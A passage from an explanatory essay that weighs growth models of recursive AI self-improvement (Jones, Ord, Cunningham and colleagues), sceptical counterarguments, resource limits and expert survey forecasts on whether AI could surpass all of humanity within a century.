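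This measure would help separate routine combination from real novelty, but the score depends on the search budget. A step that today's prover can't find may be routine for next year's, even though the proof hasn't changed. The measure also doesn't distinguish fruitful surprises from useless ones, because a pointless detour can be just as hard to predict.

The most direct test would be to have AI systems and mathematicians each propose a hundred new problems or definitions, without revealing who wrote which. Ten years later, researchers would count how many from each group other people were still using. This would test both the choice of problems and the usefulness of concepts, but a laboratory that started today with its best model would not have the results until 2036.

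## What growth models say about reaching that level within a century

Benchmarks and solved problems are evidence of what software can do now. To estimate what it could do by the 2120s, researchers need a model of how fast it improves. The simplest models extrapolate from past growth in computing. Others add a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### Extending the trend in computing

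Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends.

| Trend | Growth a year | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | Six decades |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5× | About a decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | About a decade |

Multiplied together, these come to 11.25× a year, which they round down to 10×. All three figures are uncertain, and one recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at 6× a year instead of 3×.

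If effective compute grows 10× a year, it increases by a factor of ten billion in a decade. A company that can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Slower growth delays this, but not beyond a century.

| Growth a year | Time to grow ten-billion-fold | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10 years | All three trends |
| 4× | About 17 years | Better chips and better algorithms, with no growth in spending |
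| 1.5× | About 57 years | Better chips only |

The ten-year date is the hardest to believe, because spending that grows 2.5× a year increases about 9,500-fold in a decade. If companies started at $100 billion a year, they would end at about $950 trillion, roughly eight times what the world now produces. Their spending would pass a tenth of world output after about five years. Faster algorithmic progress could make up for slower growth in spending. If algorithms improved 6× a year, they and better chips would together give growth of 9× a year, even if spending stayed flat.

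The 17-year date doesn't depend on growth in spending, but it depends heavily on better algorithms. Better chips would contribute a factor of about 840 over that time, and algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of 12 million. Genewein and colleagues calculate that at this combined rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

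The 57-year date assumes that chips will keep improving for almost as long as they already have, but they may reach a physical limit first. If each operation erases a thousand bits, today's chips use roughly 260,000 times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle allows. Chips would reach that minimum in about 31 years if their energy efficiency improved by 1.5× a year, and further gains would need designs that erase fewer bits.

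The comparison with humanity also requires less than a factor of ten billion. A company that can already run a million copies needs 8,000 times as many to outnumber everyone alive. That takes about 4 years if the number grows 10× a year, 6 or 7 years at 4×, and 22 years at 1.5×.

All of these figures measure the amount of labour, not the quality of thought. Developers could use the extra computing power to train better systems instead, but each copy would then probably need more computing power to run, so there would be fewer copies. Nobody knows how much better the systems would be. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each new ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially.

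### When AI improves AI

An extrapolation treats the growth rate as given. A feedback model tries to explain it, and most recent ones start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises.
- $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is how productive each one is.
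- $\lambda$ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast.
- $\beta$ (beta) is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is 0.6, each doubling of $A$ cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a third.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down in percentage terms. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes this. Let $A$ be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research work, and let $C$ be the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is $L = CA$, because doubling the efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

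$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If the computing power stays constant, $\delta C^{\lambda}$ is just a number, $k$. Writing $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$ leaves

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The exponent $r$ is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.5 a year, so that efficiency initially grows at a rate of 50% a year. Then for any $r$ other than 1,

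$$A(t) = \left[1 + 0.5(1-r)t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

and for $r = 1$ the growth is exponential, $A(t) = e^{0.5t}$.

| $r$ | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 182 | 676 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 25 | 7,776 | 161,051 |
| 1 | 12 | 90 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2 | 32 | 100,000 | Infinite since year 10 | Infinite since year 10 |

With $r = 1.2$ (for example, if $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.6), $A$ becomes infinite at year 10, which is the most extreme mathematical form of an intelligence explosion. With $r = 0.8$, the formula becomes $(1+0.1t)^5$. The annual growth rate falls steadily and is below 5% by the end of the century, but $A$ has risen about 160,000-fold by then. If the system initially did the work of 50,000 experts, it would end up doing the work of 8 billion.

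Software might therefore have time to pass the whole-species threshold without an explosion, as long as $A$ measures what matters. Even within the model, this isn't guaranteed, because with $r = 0.5$ the same 50,000 experts grow to only about 34 million, and $k$ could be much smaller than the invented value of 0.5.

### Explosions without infinity

Nobody expects a real quantity of this kind to become infinite. Ord's aim is to find out what would make growth head that way, and he shows that the usual equation makes it look easier than it is. He replaces $kA^r$ with any function $f(A)$ and adds up the time that each small step upwards takes. The time needed to reach infinity is

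$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For the example with $r = 1.2$, the integral comes to exactly 10 years. For exponential growth it is infinite.

Some growth is faster than exponential but doesn't meet the blow-up condition. If $f(A) = A\log A$ and $A$ starts at 2, then $A$ is about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. $A$ eventually exceeds any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew.

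This kind of growth looks like a rare exception only if one ignores that improvement happens in steps. An AI system has to design a successor, and someone has to train that successor, before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so $A$ cannot become infinite by then, however large the gain from each generation.

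In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple case in which AI takes over chip research and each doubling in chip speed makes the AI researchers work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if designing and making a new chip always takes at least a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years, and each later one takes a month. Chips would then get about 4,000 times faster every year, with no singularity.

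Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving how the model is trained takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in AI development, settle into much faster exponential growth and then level off.

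Ruling out growth to infinity changes very little about whether software could pass humanity within a century. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year. If passing humanity would take three centuries of research at today's pace, it would take thirty years with that speed-up.

It matters more where growth levels off. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling.

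| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must run experiments and can't predict every chaotic system |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program |
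| Training data | Much human knowledge is hard to put into words, and nobody has recorded it |
| The starting system | Weaknesses in the first AI may stall the process before any other limit applies |

The ceilings on intelligence and on resources are very probably far above humanity, given how many mistakes people make and how much computation physics allows. Any of the other four ceilings could be below the whole-species threshold. A century gives researchers time to switch to a different kind of chip or algorithm, or to collect the missing data, so such a ceiling might only cause a delay, though the equation doesn't include how long it would last.

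### The case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions that its supporters haven't justified. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that fast growth in the past isn't enough. For example, in 1960 researchers fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

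The claim here is weaker than the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, because it allows a hundred years. Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. Intelligence that grew 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. Over a century, the slower rate gives only a sevenfold increase, but the faster one gives a factor of about 10¹⁵. Someone can therefore accept most of Thorstad's case against an explosion and still expect software to pass humanity by the 2120s. But his reasons for expecting growth to slow apply to both claims.

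One of them is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems themselves.

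But the Jones equation already includes this difficulty, as $\beta$. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$, not merely on whether ideas get harder to find. Chips also kept improving throughout the period Thorstad describes, because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Human research effort can't grow at that rate for ever, but AI labour could grow far faster for a long time.

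Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, which found that exponentially more computing power had brought only steady gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became that much more intelligent.

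Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. Ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points each decade improves steadily by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't tell from chess results alone which is more like intelligence. This uncertainty also weakens the optimists' case. A 160,000-fold rise in $A$ is impressive if $A$ counts useful researchers, but much less so if humanity's advantage depends on something that grows with the logarithm of $A$, because the natural logarithm of 160,000 is only about 12.

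A simpler version of the sceptical argument comes from Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Bostrom had proposed that intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, $O$, divided by its resistance to improvement, $R$, which he called recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If a system applies its own intelligence to improving itself while $R$ stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observes that $R$ might rise with intelligence too. If $O = 2I + 1$ and $R = I + 1$, for example, growth never exceeds 2 units a year, however intelligent the system becomes. This is not an explosion, but a system that starts at 1 still reaches about 200 within a century. Whether 200 would exceed the intelligence of the whole human species depends on the unit, which neither Bostrom nor Benthall supplies.

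Benthall also gives a reason why resistance should rise. Any intelligent system has to predict things, and he identifies four ways to predict better:

1. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
2. It can calculate faster, but only as fast as its hardware allows.
3. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no way of knowing which are better without evidence.
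4. It can get better data, but that means interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code, and needs better hardware and data, though he acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive. It is a good argument against an intelligence explosion inside a single isolated computer. It is weaker over a century, because people and AI systems could build many generations of hardware and gather a lot of data in that time. The limit on accuracy may also be far off, because practical programs only roughly approximate ideal reasoning.

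### How strong the feedback is today

AI already helps with AI research, so economists can try to measure how much AI progress speeds up further progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

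Their test follows a small improvement round the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient.
2. This raises the index by about 0.065 points, going by how scores have risen with computing power in the past.
3. The better models make AI research more productive by some percentage for each point. This is the number that nobody has measured well.
4. A 1% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since both have roughly tripled every year.

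For the loop to return the 1% that went in, each point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1. The acceleration sustains itself if the effect is larger than that; otherwise the feedback still adds to progress from other sources, but each round returns less than the one before.

To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

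The researchers conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining. They think 9% is likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Engineering is also only part of research, which requires computing power for experiments. But the 9% figure is an average over a period when the effect seems to have been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

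The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year, but they also list an estimate of 10 times. If the higher figure is right and research effort has still only tripled, each increase in effort produces about twice as much progress. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7%, which would put the estimate of 9% above it without any change in how useful AI is to researchers.

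Ord also cautions that whether growth explodes depends on the whole curve, while any measurement covers only a short stretch of it. Cunningham and colleagues also think growth could come in spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of its design that are easy to test and then has to wait for progress on the rest. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can make it only twice as fast. A measurement below the threshold in 2026 is therefore decent evidence against an explosion under way now, but very weak evidence about 2060.

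### Power, chips and data

Both kinds of model can fail if a resource runs out, most obviously electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3× a year. If energy efficiency improves 1.5× a year, electricity use has to grow about 2.2× a year. If AI now uses 1% of the world's electricity, or about 35 gigawatts, then in less than six years it would need as much electricity as the whole world now uses. The present trend must therefore slow down soon, unless the world builds power stations far faster than it ever has.

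Local opposition could slow it earlier. Such opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

Improvements in chips also face limits. Thorstad notes that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Many forecasters expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end this decade, and most of the others think it has already ended.

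A shortage of computing power might also hold back algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic improvements work well only in very large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. An explosion driven by software alone would then be impossible. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs precisely because they expected runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

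Developers may also run out of high-quality text for training models. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this will happen later this decade. Models can also learn from simulations and from their own attempts at problems, but today's models can get worse when they train on their own unchecked output. Nobody knows whether more capable models would have the same problem.

Shortages are much more likely to stop software from reaching that level within ten years than within a century. At the middle estimate of what a brain does, matching the computation of all human brains with the chips of the mid-2020s would take 6 terawatts, about 170 times the 35 gigawatts in the example. If electricity supply grew by only 3% a year, it would be 19 times larger after a century. Chips would then need to become nine times more efficient, even if AI's share of the electricity never rose above 1%. They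 could in principle improve far more than that. Even if the brain estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the chips needed would still use much more energy per operation than the Landauer minimum.

Better AI systems also bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data to improve them further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms, but it could still matter over a century.

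### Why the models say less about discovery

In the feedback equation, $A$ measures how efficiently AI does research work, not how good its ideas are. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and writes that an actual intelligence explosion still needs its own model. The equation suits problems where more work reliably brings more progress. AI research has many of these, because developers can quickly measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster.

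Ord points out that ability may level off in areas where a computer can't check the results, so even unlimited effective compute might not be enough there. Similarly, he says a model with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the benchmark, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into one of their models by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could keep getting better at making its own training efficient while its other abilities improved slowly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier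 fields.

The division may not last. A narrow system working only to raise its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far less data, which would help with almost everything. AI also seems to be getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the researchers faced those decisions during projects already under way, so the comparison tests judgement within a project more than the ability to find a new field.

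The step from $L$ to $CA$ matters even more. Jones's equation describes human researchers, who choose their own problems and invent their own concepts as well as doing the work. Replacing them with copies of an AI system assumes that the copies can do all of this. Suppose instead that they can do the work but a fixed number of people, $H$, still have to find the problems, and that both contribute equally:

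$$L = \sqrt{H \times CA}$$

The exponent is now $r = 1 + \lambda/2 - \beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.6, it falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The research field that would have exploded in ten years now slows steadily, because the supply of human judgement doesn't grow.

Ord's generation time has a similar effect. If it takes twenty years to learn whether a new concept is useful, a century allows only five rounds, however short the loop for improving algorithms becomes. Nobody has data to estimate the gain per round, but five rounds would multiply what software could discover by 32 if each doubled it and by 100,000 if each increased it tenfold.

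## What experts and forecasters expect

The growth models depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Other researchers have instead asked experts for an overall judgement. Most questions in the best-known surveys are about software that outdoes individual workers. A few are about systems far beyond the best experts, but none are about software surpassing the whole human species.

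### When software will match human workers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times between 2016 and 2024. Its main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

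| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives them as 45 and 122 years from the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts collected the newest round's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Their answers predate all AI results from 2025 and 2026, including the proofs of open mathematical problems.

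The definition covers "every task", which is as broad as the whole-species threshold, but it compares software with human workers rather than with the whole species. If a task can be something that thirty thousand people do together, such as finding a vaccine, a system that met the definition would be close to the threshold. But most respondents probably had in mind jobs that one person can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel that uses a more precise definition of AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform a professional at the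 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, much as Genewein and colleagues fix theirs at 2010.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

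Experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%. Together, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when a straight line between the experts' dates puts the conditional chance at 62.5%. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

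The panellists were also predicting what other panellists would say, which is not quite the same as predicting AI. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easily readers can confuse the two. In an earlier survey, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after complaints.

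Forecasters on the website Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first forecast is for a single system that can pass several tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The second adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car. A system could pass all of them and still be far less capable than a research laboratory.

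### When software will go far beyond them

AI Impacts came closest to asking about the whole-species threshold in a follow-up question in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to say how likely machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would then be. The median of 282 answers was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

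The 2023 estimate gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Multiplying that by the 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of HLMI gives a rough forecast of a 30% chance of such machines by 2077. The implied figure should be somewhat higher, because HLMI could arrive later, say in 2055, and vastly better machines could still follow before 2077. If the 60% hasn't changed, using the newest date for HLMI moves the forecast from 2077 to 2072.

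In the question, "vastly better" means "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine lawyer no better than a human one would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. It would meet the whole-species threshold only if huge numbers of cheap copies could together do what humanity can.

AI Impacts asked another group how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 80%, higher than the 60% for machines vastly better at all professions. These answers are consistent if respondents expect machines to speed up most research while people keep up in a few professions.

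In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence a survey asking when they expected superintelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that none of the respondents expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. The "more than 25 years" answer had no upper limit, so the survey can't show how many expected superintelligence within a century.

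A newer survey by the news site Cybernews, with 103 respondents in October 2026, defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 20.6% of respondents expected it in six to ten years, 12.7% expected it in more than 25 years, and 5.9% thought it already existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough, while just over half thought AGI would.

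This result differs sharply from Etzioni's, but the two groups are hard to compare because Etzioni surveyed eminent researchers, while Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to preprints. The 5.9% is about six people, who must have understood the definition very differently from most of their colleagues.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has AI surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task around the end of 2027, though the group presented this as a plausible path, not its median forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Forecasts that depend on benchmark trends like this one are less credible if those trends don't carry over to real work.

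All these questions compare AI with human professionals or the best individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a comparison with the whole species when it asked experts how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, they gave an 11% chance to the top level of the scale, a change comparable to the rise of humans. But hundreds of millions of ordinary AI workers might change society that much without being more intelligent than humanity.

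### How wording changes the answer

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet in the 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why such a gap appears in every round. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete cases may have made them more cautious.

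Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. In 2023 the first group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, while the second group gave a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date averages the two, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

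The survey's forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. In an extreme case, half of the respondents might be sure that HLMI will arrive by 2040 and the other half sure that it won't arrive before 2100. The average would then stay at 50% from 2040 to 2100, and a few extra respondents on either side could move the year when it reaches 50% from one end of that period to the other.

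The choice of respondents can make a survey's forecast dates earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Including more company staff would probably have made the AI Impacts dates earlier.

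### Forecasts about research

None of these surveys properly separates task execution from open-ended discovery. AI Impacts comes closest with a list of 39 tasks, a few of which involve research. In 2023 respondents expected most of the 39 to be feasible within ten years, but gave later dates for the research tasks:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
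| Research and write such a paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

Respondents evidently thought research was harder for AI than most other work, but solving a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, is still an assigned task.

These dates also conflict with the date for HLMI. In the same survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 24 years, and a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years. Different respondents answered the two questions, but a consistent group could hardly expect software to master every task before it could solve that problem.

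Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as among the last to be automated, with 91 mentions, followed by jobs in the life, physical and social sciences, with 77. They may have thought that discovery would be the last thing to automate. As AI researchers, who do computer and mathematical work, they may also have overrated the difficulty of their own profession.

Researchers could better survey expectations about discovery by asking when AI will introduce a concept that answers a question no person had posed and that specialists still use ten years later. Even this question would cover only one discovery, and software would have to keep making such discoveries to surpass the whole species.

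### Forecasts that were too early and too late

The best-known failed prediction is Herbert Simon's. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) quotes his 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. Others date the prediction to 1965, when it appeared in another of his books. With either date, it was wrong by at least four decades. I. J. Good was also wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

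Forecasts from the past few years have more often predicted AI progress too late than too early. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by around 2050, and OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

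Superforecasters have also changed their minds. Thirty-one of them answered a question in 2022 about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Henshall reports median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The 2026 panel's figures imply about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ, but much of this increase is probably a real change of view.

Respondents may have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking of answers makes training easy, but not in other areas, so the current dates are not necessarily too late. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. The release of ChatGPT seems to have changed the general mood more than expectations about particular abilities.

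Knowing a subject well also does not guarantee skill at forecasting it. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts, mostly about politics. Henshall reports that the forecasts were often no better than chance, and that the more famous experts tended to do worse. Superforecasters do better on questions about the next two years, but nobody has shown that they are accurate over several decades.

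### Bengio's change of view

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, once declined to predict when AI might surpass humans. In his blog post *Superintelligence*, a response to a January 2022 newspaper article, he wrote that there was no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI, because research can stall for decades on one problem or speed up after a breakthrough. He was still confident that people could build AI more intelligent than themselves, because brains are machines and software could avoid some human biases and use more memory. But he thought it far from certain that AI could become "wildly more intelligent", since many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

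International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* reports that he later said in a TED talk that people had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might now be only a few years away. This is a large change in his view of timing, and he had previously criticised confident predictions. It doesn't remove his doubt about how far AI could surpass people, which matters more for a comparison with the whole species.

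### How much weight to give the forecasts

Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes, which is one reason to take large surveys seriously. It works much less well when everyone makes the same mistake. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ experts is only as accurate as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 2023 question about HLMI had 1,714 answers. With a correlation of 0.2, which is an invented figure, they would be worth about five independent opinions. The real correlation may well be higher, because AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks.

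The 30% chance of vastly better machines by 2077 is a judgment rather than a measurement, and 10% or 60% would be about as easy to defend. Defending 0.1% would be harder, because it would require a strong reason to think that most of the people who build and study these systems are badly wrong. The surveys are good evidence that informed people do not consider the possibility negligible, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Apart from company staff who have seen unreleased models, respondents were judging from the same arguments, test results and trends that anyone else can examine.
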